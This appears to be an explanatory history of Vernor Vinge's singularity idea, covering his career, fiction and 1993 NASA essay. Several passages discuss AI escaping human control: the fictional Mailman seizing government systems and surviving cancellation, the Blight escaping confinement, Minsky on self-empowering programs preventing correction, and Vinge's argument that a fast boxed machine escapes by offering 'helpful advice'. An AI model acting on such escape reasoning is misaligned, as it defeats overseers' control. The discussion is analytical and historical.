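# Vernor Vinge at San Diego State and the making of the singularity idea, 1972 to 2000

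## Vinge at San Diego State and the first use of the word "singularity"

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000. Outside fiction, he is known mostly for the technological singularity, the idea that humans will create minds more intelligent than their own, and that events from then on will not make sense to humans the way earlier progress did. He first used the word in this sense at a conference in 1982, then in print in January 1983. Most parts of the idea were older, as he repeatedly pointed out.

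### A teacher who wrote in the breaks

Vinge grew up in East Lansing, Michigan, where his father taught geography at Michigan State University. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics there in 1966 and a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971, according to the New York Times obituary by Sandomir (2024), *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79*. San Diego State hired him to teach mathematics in 1972.

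He began "playing with real computers" only after that, he told Hafner (2001) for the profile *A Scientist's Art*. His courses drifted towards computer science, and he came to teach networks and operating systems, which he called a constant source of ideas for stories. He got tenure in 1977. His academic papers had nothing to do with the future of intelligence; Hafner mentions one on approximation by Faber polynomials and another on teaching the programming language FORTH. Vinge said his views on the singularity came from watching computers at a professional level and liking to think about where they might go, and he claimed no research insight behind them.

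One trend he watched was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two at little extra cost. In a 2000 radio interview that Sandomir quotes, Vinge reasoned that if the doubling continued, computers would at some point become as intellectually powerful as people, "assuming someone can program them". That is a big proviso, because Moore's law concerns hardware, not how to write the software.

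Because of his teaching, Vinge wrote fiction almost entirely in the summers and over Christmas, even in his more productive years, as he told Blaschke in the 2003 interview *Vernor Vinge*. In summer he kept to an eight-day week, writing five pages a day for five days and then taking three days off. He estimated that his whole output equaled what most writers produce in four or five years.

Vinge retired in 2000 to write full time. John Carroll, a colleague in the computer science department and later the executor of his estate, told Sandomir that Vinge liked teaching and that students liked him, but that "something had to give" because only Vinge could write his novels, while others could teach his courses. Vinge hoped that with about four times as many hours for writing, he might write four times as much, but he also feared that without colleagues to talk to he might write less than before.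 Three years later he told Blaschke that his output had been somewhere between the two and that he was a little disappointed.

### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's letter

The problem that led to the singularity came out of a story Vinge wrote in 1962, as a senior in high school. In his notes to *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. This is intelligence amplification, or IA, which means using computers to make an existing mind smarter rather than building a separate artificial one. Vinge's younger sister listened to the plot and told him it sounded dull, except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists would test the device. He wrote about the chimpanzee instead, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the story. It appeared in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!"

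The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old child and would rather read science fiction than study history. Army scientists have joined his brain to an advanced optical computer. They needed a connection to the government's central files only while programming the computer, but it has stayed open by mistake, and within six weeks Norman has absorbed every secret the United States has. He breaks out of the most secure base in the country and works out that there is a Soviet spy ring the security services have missed. He fails only because he strays too far from the computer and his mind breaks down.

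General Pederson, who has to clean up, wants the research stopped because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we." He also sees that, unlike the cheap fusion generator that has already upset the story's economy, a device that raises intelligence increases the capacity to invent everything else. Then he learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog. He reasons that a Soviet leader will sooner or later use the technique on himself, and decides that the Americans must do so first, although he expects that to end badly too. The story already contains much of the later argument, including the difficulty of stopping the research.

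Vinge never wrote the sequel about the amplified human. He did once try something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took it as a practical rule. A writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, or show them in disguise. (He later noticed that one could also make them senile.)

The difficulty is real in fiction, because an author would have to be able to think a superhuman character's thoughts in order to write them. Vinge drew a wider lesson from it. He had extrapolated technology in a straight line and found himself, as he put it, "precipitated over an abyss". But a novelist's inability to portray a superhuman mind is not quite the same as anyone's inability to foresee what will happen. A chess beginner who cannot work out a grandmaster's moves can still predict quite safely who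 will win.

### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge later found that others had come close to the same idea. The word goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a long memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam gives the conversation only that one sentence, with no date and no direct quotation from von Neumann, before turning to his friend's sense of humour.

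"Essential singularity" is a technical term that both men would have used with care, or as a joke. In complex analysis, it means a point where, in any neighbourhood, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Knowing what the function did a little earlier therefore does not help predict what it will do next.

The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent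 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step of this argument is sound given the definition. If people built a machine much better than they are at building machines, it should be able to improve on their work. The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. A runaway requires each generation to find the next improvement about as easy as the last, or easier, and that doesn't follow from the definition. If each step is sufficiently harder than the last, the gains shrink and the process levels off.

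Good thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the cost of a machine equal to a person. This was his answer to people who saw no use in a machine that merely equaled a person, one of whom had remarked on British television that there is an easier way of making human brains. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, but added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

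Good based his paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and Vinge wrote his chimpanzee story in 1962. Vinge did not think the close timing was a coincidence. He came to see his outlook in the 1960s as a product of ideas spread by Good, by the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider and by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.

According to Ulam, von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" for a break in history caused by technological progress in general. Vinge insisted on a narrower cause, the creation through technology of something smarter than a human being. He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that this was the fundamental reason for the singularity, and that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its entry *Singularity*. In one version of his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge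 wrote that without superhuman minds there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Fast progress that people still direct may exhaust or bewilder them, but with enough time they could follow it, because it comes from minds like theirs.

Good identified this cause correctly, and he asked in passing about the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge made that question central to his argument. In discussions of his work, "unknowability" refers to his claim that people living before the event cannot understand the world after it.

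Readers began confusing Vinge's idea with von Neumann's almost at once. In a Marc Stiegler story published in *Analog* in 1989 and quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character credits Vinge with the idea but explains it as von Neumann did, as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up.

### The 1982 panel

Vinge first used the term "singularity" in 1982 at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held at Carnegie Mellon University. He was on a panel with the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He recalled in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge* that he had said human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that what came after superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. He probably thought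 of the comparison to a black hole while he was speaking.

Vinge liked to explain the point with Mark Twain and a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain the place to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had surprising consequences, but people could understand them once they arrived, as Twain could. Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence would put people in the goldfish's position. The comparison illustrates the claim but gives it little support, because a goldfish has no language and cannot follow any explanation, whereas people can follow a great many, including some from minds far better than their own.

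These accounts of the panel all come from Vinge, who gave them about two decades or more later. He thought the term was the only thing he had said there that made a special difference.

### The *Omni* column

In January 1983, the popular science and science fiction magazine *Omni* published a piece of about 900 words by Vinge on its "First Word" opinion page. The piece is the earliest example of "singularity" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, and Vinge described it in his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

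Vinge's central claim was that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity". He described this transition as being as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and expected the world to pass far beyond human understanding.

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function or equation stops behaving normally, often because some value becomes infinite. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Growth can have one too. Suppose x is the level of technology. If x grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = kx, it follows an exponential curve, which gets very steep but is finite on every date. If x grows in proportion to its square, so that dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting level, and x becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀).

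Some readers took Vinge to be predicting a curve of this second kind. A contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of responses from 1998, objected that "a simple resistive term" removes any singularity, and that there is always some resistance. The objection is fair as mathematics, because subtracting a drag of cx³ from the growth rate makes x settle at k/c instead of growing to infinity.

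But Vinge did not need the infinity. When the equations of general relativity give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, physicists usually conclude that the theory no longer applies there and that they need a better one. He wanted this part of the meaning. His story notes contain nearly the same sentence as the column, but with a plainer explanation in place of the black hole: "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This would still happen if intelligence levelled off at a finite point well above the human level, so the objection from resistance works only if the levelling-off comes below, at or not far above that level.

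Vinge told *Lightspeed* that he had been thinking of how few kinds of information one can get out of a black hole. That limit comes from the black hole's horizon, the surface from within which no signal escapes, and has little to do with the infinite density at the centre. Physicists can hope to replace a failed model with a better one, as "new models must be applied" suggests, but nobody outside a horizon can see in, however good the theory. Vinge used both pictures but leaned towards the horizon, the stronger one. In 1995 he told *Wired*, in a passage that Elon University has preserved, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

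Vinge wrote in *Omni* that people were now speeding up the evolution of intelligence itself, and that whether they did the work in "silicon or DNA" would make little difference to the outcome. His definition depends only on the level of the resulting mind, so an artificial intelligence, a person joined to a computer as Norman the chimpanzee was, and a person with an improved brain would all qualify.

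The route matters a good deal to the people involved, though. A friend in robotics once told Vinge that he accepted everything about the singularity except its unintelligibility. The friend said the new world would make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and he meant to ride it. Vinge granted the point when he retold the story to Lightspeed. If the singularity came through intelligence amplification, people who had been amplified could understand the world after it, though people as they are now could not.

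In the *Omni* column, Vinge also complained that the singularity made honest extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, because superhuman minds would come before starships. He thought this already troubled a number of science-fiction writers. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world would stay intelligible. Vinge had wanted interstellar empires since he was a boy, but they now looked to him like events of a post-human era. He told Blaschke this was sad, since neither he nor his readers were post-human. A very large disaster was one of the obvious ways around the problem, because it would set technology back to a level that a writer can describe.

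## The fiction: True Names, Marooned in Realtime and A Fire Upon the Deep

### *True Names* (1981)

In 1978 or 1979, San Diego State got a small computer, a PDP-11/44, with a few telephone lines for dialling in. Vinge wanted to use it from home, so he bought a very expensive display and a modem that carried about thirty characters a second. While he was looking around the system, a stranger started a conversation with him through Talk, a program that let two users type messages to each other. The stranger gave an implausible name, Vinge did the same, and each tried to work out who the other was. Finally Vinge typed that he had to go because he was really a personality simulator, and if he kept talking his artificial nature would become obvious. The historian Janet Abbate quotes this version of his excuse in *True Risks*. Vinge told Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in *Wired*,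 that after breaking the connection he thought he had just lived a science-fiction story.

Vinge wrote *True Names* (1981) between June 1979 and January 1980. Its hero, Roger Pollack, writes interactive novels for a living and breaks into computer systems for fun under the name Mr. Slippery. He and his fellow hackers enter the network through electrodes on the scalp and experience it as a fantasy landscape of swamps and castles. They call themselves warlocks and hide their real names even from one another. Government agents discover Pollack's name and use it to make him hunt the Mailman, a newcomer they fear much more than him.

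In *True Names*, the Mailman is taking over the United States by altering the government's programs and records. For thirty years the government has been turning its rules into programs that allocate resources, suggest laws and outline military strategy. Officials discovered the tampering only because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and these did not match the computer records. They can check the programs directly only in the older departments, where about thirty percent show tampering.

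The Mailman never converses in real time and usually takes a day or two to answer. The hackers wonder whether the delay means the Mailman is off the planet, perhaps an alien. Erythrina, the best of them, eventually works out that the Mailman is an artificial mind. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. It wrote a small core program that would live inside a large system and gradually grow in power and awareness, whatever the operators did. The managers cancelled the project because they feared a Frankenstein's monster, or at least a threat to their own power, and because the program was slow and expensive. Erythrina guesses that somebody carelessly left a copy behind and that it grew as the network did.

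The delay is the time the Mailman needs to think. It needs hours of processing to produce seconds of self-awareness, and Erythrina estimates that it has been conscious for fifteen or twenty hours in several years of running. If "several" means three, that is about one second of thought for every twenty-five minutes. Ordinary programs handle anything that has to happen fast. The strongest of them, DON.MAC, nearly kills both hackers, but Erythrina notices that it has no imagination and concludes that it is not self-aware.

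Nobody controls the Mailman, but it hasn't rebelled against anyone. Erythrina says it "was only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect the system, and it had come to protect the system from its owners as well. I. J. Good had hoped for an ultraintelligent machine docile enough to explain how to control it. The Mailman causes trouble by faithfully carrying out its assigned task, because that task did not include leaving people in charge.

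The hackers beat it by becoming superhuman themselves, through an extreme form of intelligence amplification. To search the whole network they need far more computing power than they have ever dared to steal, so they use the government's machines and then seize most of the others on Earth. At first the flood of data is almost painful. Then Erythrina realises that they should let the captured computers process the data too, much as parts of the brain process what the eyes and ears take in. After that, Pollack's old self is "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become", and no one can cash a cheque without his noticing.

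After they win, Pollack and Erythrina could rule the world. Erythrina runs a simulation and finds that they would have to destroy at least four cities, maybe six, and later set up a secret police. They decide against it and start handing the machines back. On the way down, Pollack notices that Erythrina is lagging behind him and realizes that one could rule as easily as two. By then he is too weak to stop her, so everyone's freedom depends on her character for a few moments before she follows him down. Pollack later reflects that every race must pass through a few years or decades when its future rests on the goodwill of one or two persons. Good's question about docility therefore applies to amplified people as much as to machines.

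These scenes come close to breaking John W. Campbell's rule that nobody can write a superhuman character, though Vinge mostly describes wider senses and greater speed. When the two hackers consider ruling the world, they count dead cities, as ordinary people might. Back in his own body, Pollack has only a fuzzy, dreamlike memory of what he was, and he feels like a fish trying to imagine what a man in an aeroplane feels. He can no longer recall any thoughts that would have needed a superhuman author.

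Erythrina turns out to be Debby Charteris, a frail old woman in a cheap apartment tower in Providence, who started out as a keypunch operator and has had a stroke. When her attention wanders on the network, her own software reloads the last thirty seconds of her short-term memory. She tells Pollack that she lagged behind because she was studying the Mailman's remains, and had found a way to make its core program accept any personality. Each time she logs in, she transfers a little more of herself to it, and she expects it to carry on as her when her body dies. She says it will be as slow as the Mailman, "at least till I design faster processors". This would be Good's feedback loop, since the mind running on the hardware would also be improving it. Pollack could probably still stop her, but he decides not to.

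Abbate reports that the designers of Habitat, an online community that Lucasfilm Games created in 1985, named *True Names* as an inspiration and put Vinge's likeness on its currency. The Cypherpunks, whose mailing list began in 1992, built tools for privacy and anonymity. They took some of their early motivation from *True Names*, and Vinge was "generally pleased" about that, according to *Re: Vinge's True Email name?*, a message May (1995) sent to the list.

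### Minsky's afterword

Marvin Minsky, who had been on the 1982 panel with Vinge, wrote an afterword for the November 1984 edition. Abbate dates the afterword to 1983, but the book has a 1984 copyright date, and a draft headed *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* is dated October 1, 1984. Most of the afterword is about the human mind. Minsky thought that people run their own minds much as the warlocks run the network, through symbols that show how to use a thing but little about how it works. He expected programming to develop the same way, with people stating what they wanted and other programs writing the code.

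Minsky saw serious risks in this. People may not know what they want, even when they think they do and just can't put it into words. They may also leave the choice of means to a servant who misunderstands the goal, as the sorcerer's apprentice did. He thought the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed "goal-achieving programs which are programmed to make themselves grow increasingly powerful". They would do this partly for the power and partly to avoid having to work out their own desires. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie would first ask what he wanted most. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

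Minsky's examples of such machines all come from fiction, and he doesn't justify the word "slightest", though there is a fairly simple argument for it. A mistake in an ordinary program does limited damage before someone corrects it. A program that keeps gaining power may become able to prevent the correction, so even a small mistake in its goals could remain. This assumes that nobody notices the mistake while the program is still weak.

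One of his examples is the Mailman, which he described as a machine with motives "of its very own". That description doesn't fit the story well, because the Mailman got its goal from the NSA. It is a better example of a servant that misunderstands its goal and is also designed to grow.

In the afterword to *True Names*, Minsky also asked whether Erythrina's copy would be an extension of her or a new person who only resembled her. He answered a slightly different question, concluding that life inside a machine could be very much like ordinary life because people are already processes running in brains. Vinge was less comfortable about what would happen to such a copy if it kept growing. He told Kelly that a mind a million or a billion times bigger than yours would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilised egg you came from. Vinge said this was "beginning to sound like death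 again", though Kelly replied that it sounded like birth.

### *Marooned in Realtime* (1986)

No superhuman minds appear in *Marooned in Realtime*, because they have already gone. The characters have travelled into the future in "bobbles", impenetrable spheres inside which time stops. The trip is one-way, as Kirkus Reviews explained when the novel appeared. The travellers are now some fifty million years ahead, on an Earth that has had no other people since the 23rd century. About 300 are left, according to Publishers Weekly's *Marooned in Realtime* (1988).

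*Marooned in Realtime* is a murder mystery. Someone tampers with the computers so that the whole settlement skips ahead a century, leaving behind Marta Korolev, one of its leaders. She survives alone for forty years and leaves a diary. Wil Brierson, a policeman from the 22nd century, has to find out who did it. During his investigation, he hears everyone's theories about what became of the human race.

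The *Introduction* to the 2013 book *Singularities* lists alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war among these theories. One survivor has a different theory. He says that almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years, and that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, the basis of all progress. By the middle of the century they could probably reach any goal that anyone could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years after that there would still be goals and striving, "but not what we could understand". He thinks it absurd to call this an extinction, and calls it a singularity, where extrapolation fails and people need new models, but "those new models are beyond our intelligence".

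Vinge explained the word in much the same way in his story notes. Stephens (2015) points out in *The Technological Singularity* that the characters cannot say what the vanished people have become, where they are or what they are doing.

Vinge's best device in the book is the survivors' equipment. Each traveller owns whatever technology existed on the day he or she left. Those who left closest to the disappearance are the "high-techs", and Fantasy Book Cafe's *Marooned in Realtime* describes them as having the highest levels of technology and power in the settlement. The survivors' departure dates show how progress accelerated, because a short difference in dates can mean a very large difference in power. That difference makes some survivors dependent on others. Brierson, an able detective in his own century, now needs the high-techs' help for almost everything.

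In *Marooned in Realtime*, the record stops with the last person to leave. Everyone who saw what happened next is gone, and the survivors are alive only because they missed it. Steep progress up to that date fits the theory that humanity became something greater, but it also fits the theory that somebody built a weapon that killed everyone, since faster progress would make such a weapon easier to build. The *Introduction* treats the singularity as the only explanation left once the characters have dismissed the others, but an empty planet is weak evidence for any of them, and no one in the novel can settle the matter. Vinge clearly prefers the singularity, and the book is better because he doesn't prove it.

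The date is later than Vinge's own estimate. He told Kelly that if his ideas were right, the singularity would come within fifty years. *Marooned in Realtime* is a sequel to *The Peace War* (1984), in which a world government holds back technology for decades, so the delay is partly due to the kind of interruption he had described in *Omni*.

### The Zones of Thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) Vinge finally wrote about interstellar civilisations, by giving the galaxy different laws of physics in different places. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the four "Zones of Thought". The Unthinking Depths are at the galaxy's core, where no intelligence can exist. The Slow Zone surrounds them and contains Earth. Machines there can think only to a limited degree, and nothing travels faster than light. The Beyond is further out, and there ships can travel faster than light, artificial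 minds can be superhuman and countless civilisations trade and quarrel. The Transcend is the outermost zone, where intelligence can become godlike and the minds that live there are known as Powers.

In *True Names*, the Mailman was slow because it lacked computing power, and better computers would have fixed that. The Zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* make a similar limit part of nature. A ship that flies inward loses its faster-than-light drive, and its computers get stupider, however well its builders designed them. Vinge told Blaschke that the Zones gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress".

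At the start of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, human researchers at the edge of the Transcend have found an archive billions of years old and hope to get rich from it. They follow its instructions and run its programs on a local network they believe is safe. By the time they understand what they have built, a hostile Power is awake and planning its escape. (Vinge argued in his NASA essay a year later that confinement does not work.) The Power, later called the Blight, has been dormant for five billion years, and it goes on to absorb millions of civilisations. A few of the humans escape with a device that might stop it.

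The researchers could start a superhuman mind from a recipe instead of inventing one. The Mailman also came from code that somebody had left behind, but it took years to grow, while in the Transcend nothing slows the process down. The danger in the novel is therefore information, and the researchers' skill matters mainly because it lets them carry out instructions whose purpose they can't judge. Nobody controls the Blight and people never outthink it, and the device that can stop it is a relic of superhuman minds.

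In Vinge's essays, the singularity is a barrier in time, and people living before it cannot see past it. A Fire Upon the Deep also makes it a barrier in space, so ordinary creatures live for ages near the Powers, whose minds they cannot understand, and sometimes do business with them. Most Powers soon lose interest in lesser beings, which makes living near them bearable and keeps them out of the plot.

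He had Fermi's paradox in mind here, the question of why we see no sign of intelligent life if it is common in the universe. One answer is that advanced civilisations become too strange for us to interact with, and Vinge told Kelly that he found it more persuasive as he watched his own civilisation becoming strange. To Blaschke he called Fermi's paradox and the singularity almost "the dual of each other", one a mystery about distant space and the other about the near future. The Zones offer a fictional answer to both, and in that fiction people on Earth hear nothing because they are in the slow part of the galaxy.

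*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place some 30,000 years earlier, entirely within the Slow Zone. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, Vinge described its setting as a universe in which "the technological optimists are not right". Computers never get past a certain level, and nobody can solve very large software problems, which he considered the main obstacle to intelligent machines in the real world as well. Civilisations reach a peak, use every resource, lose all flexibility and fall. One faction makes up for the lack of thinking machines by enslaving people and altering their minds so that they work obsessively at a single task. The characters mistake the Slow Zone's limits for laws of the universe. As SF Encyclopedia notes, readers of the earlier novel know that the Beyond is close by, but the characters never find out.

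### Keeping superhuman minds offstage

Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". His novels deal with this by limiting superhuman minds or keeping them at a distance. The Mailman is slow and hidden, the amplified hackers soon shrink back to normal, the people of the 23rd century have left, and the Powers live far away. He told Blaschke that you can often see where a hard science fiction author has put something in to hold superhuman minds back, so that the story can still be about "human-size characters". Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), called the singularity "completely kooky" but thought that Vinge's belief in it had forced him to invent one of the coolest universes ever. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011), she compared the constraint to the sonnet form.

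Stories like these can tell us something about real machines because a writer has to work out how things would happen, and a reader can check the steps. In *True Names*, the Mailman gains power by changing the programs that carry out the government's rules, which is less conspicuous than seizing its weapons. It survives cancellation because nobody counts the copies. An engineer can ask whether either would work in a real system, regardless of the story's quality.

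These stories are much worse evidence of what is likely. Pollack and Erythrina give up power because Vinge made them decent people, and another writer could have had them keep it without changing anything else. The Mailman's slowness is at least a guess about how much computing a mind needs, but Vinge made up the Zones only so that he could have interstellar empires.

A novelist who can't describe a world run by superhuman minds will choose one where something restrains them, which also biases which stories get written. Vinge did this repeatedly, although he expected no such restraint in reality. His critics later disputed whether people would find a world run by such minds so hard to understand. But if he was even partly right, novels, including his own, are least likely to depict the futures he expected.

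## The 1993 NASA essay, step by step

On 30 and 31 March 1993, NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held the VISION-21 symposium at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted people from different disciplines to think about the technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge was a keynote speaker, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality. He told the audience that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

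The written version is Vinge's fullest statement of his argument. *Whole Earth Review* printed it that winter as "Technological Singularity", with slight changes that left out a few of the better passages.

### Four routes and a date

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

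Vinge took the number of routes as another reason for confidence. Having several routes helps less if they are likely to fail together, and he said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has an even chance of working. If all four are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent. If the first three succeed or fail together, they count as one route and the chance falls to 75 percent.

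He also wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one soon afterwards. This is an assertion, although faster computers would at least let the same mind run faster. In the symposium's panel discussion, moderator Geoffrey Landis asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that the word "design" might have to be "weakened". He said programmers of the largest systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions and keeping whatever worked, without understanding every step. He added that parents don't fully understand their children either.

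In Moravec's example from robotics, the computer vision programs that researchers wrote by hand in the 1970s never worked properly. Once computers were about a hundred times more powerful, programs that learned their own settings by trial and error did much better. This is evidence that people can make things they could not have written out themselves, though a good vision program is still far from a mind that surpasses its makers.

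Vinge based his date mostly on the trend in computer hardware, which had been remarkably steady for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Getting a date from the hardware trend also requires knowing how much computing a brain does, and there was no agreement on this. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers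 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, which gives 2007. At that rate, a ten-billionfold increase takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, which gives 2042. Each extra factor of ten in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds about five years. The experts' estimates differed by seven factors of ten, so even a perfectly regular trend left an uncertainty of 35 years.

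Vinge also expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He thought it far-fetched that anyone would settle for a mind that ran slowly on weaker hardware, like the Mailman in *True Names*. But the majority's range for when hardware would match the brain already extended to 2032, without any extra time for software. His limit of 2030 was therefore a personal judgement, and the workshop's figures were compatible with much later dates. The notes from Moravec's own session in Westlake give 2030 to 2050 for machines more intelligent than their makers, which overlaps with Vinge's forecast only at 2030.

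### The runaway

Vinge expected Good's intelligence explosion to follow once superhuman minds existed, and he supported this with a comparison from evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A machine that ran such simulations much faster would outpace people in the same way.

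The claim about people is true, but its extension to machines is an analogy. Imagining an outcome saves time only if one's picture of the world is accurate enough, and correcting that picture may take experiments that thinking can't speed up. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online companion to a later book on superintelligence, allows for such experiments but predicts that they won't hinder a superintelligence much. Whether that is right depends on how much a very good mind can learn from a few tests, which the comparison with natural selection doesn't show.

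Vinge thought that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably come in the next century. The change might happen "in the blink of an eye", and might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two. He sometimes thought he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

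### Signs that it was coming, or wasn't

Vinge lists some symptoms to look for in the meantime. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small elite did truly productive work and technological unemployment finally became real. Radical ideas would also spread faster. When Vinge began writing, it was easy to have ideas that took decades to catch on. By 1993 he thought the delay was about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Neither symptom is a very good test, because ordinary automation and better communications could produce both without superhuman minds.

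He was more specific about what would count against his prediction. Vinge did not try to answer the well-known arguments by the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle that machines could not have minds. He thought that if they were right, or if the brain really was ten orders of magnitude ahead of computer hardware, the singularity might never happen and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

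The reason is that engineers need computers to design better computers. Each generation of hardware is more complex, so they have to automate more of the design work, and if the machines can't do that work, progress slows. The world would have very powerful computers and superb signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". This would probably look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

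So the fifty-year calculation above may be too generous, because it assumes that the doublings continue for as long as necessary. Vinge doubted that they would if machines stayed far below human ability. He deserves credit for naming a sign that people could check within about ten years. But he expected critics of machine intelligence to have "good press" until hardware matched the brain, so a lack of intelligent machines before then would not have counted against him.

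### Why he thought nobody could stop it

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He thought that work toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. General Pederson had reasoned nearly the same way about the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!"

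This claim is about incentives, and Vinge offers no historical evidence for it. It is quite convincing for small steps. People could build a superhuman machine without wanting one if each improvement was worth making for its own sake and the last one looked much like the others. The claim is less convincing if governments can recognise the last step. A government that fears the machine itself, and not just an enemy who owns one, gains nothing by building it first. It would prefer that nobody build it, and would mostly need a way to check that its rivals had stopped. Vinge doesn't discuss whether such checks could work.

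In the panel discussion that NASA transcribed, Carol Stoker asked about the prospect of people building machines that would put them out of business within fifty years: "is that where we want to be?" Krueger answered that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go". He began to say what would happen to those who did not get there first, but Stoker moved on.

### Confinement and the million-to-one prisoner

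If people could not prevent such a machine, they might still control it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat. But he had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could use them safely by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results.

Vinge considered physical confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own houses, with only a limited data connection to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of its own time the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

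The version in *Technological Singularity* mentions only "a way to escape", which leaves out the best part of the argument. In the original, the machine can get out even if its keepers are careful, because they built it for its advice and free it by following that advice.

The exact ratio is not very important. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* puts the likely advantage of machine superintelligences at 10,000 times or more on existing hardware. At 10,000 to one, a minute for the keepers would still be about a week for the prisoner, and a night's sleep would be about nine years.

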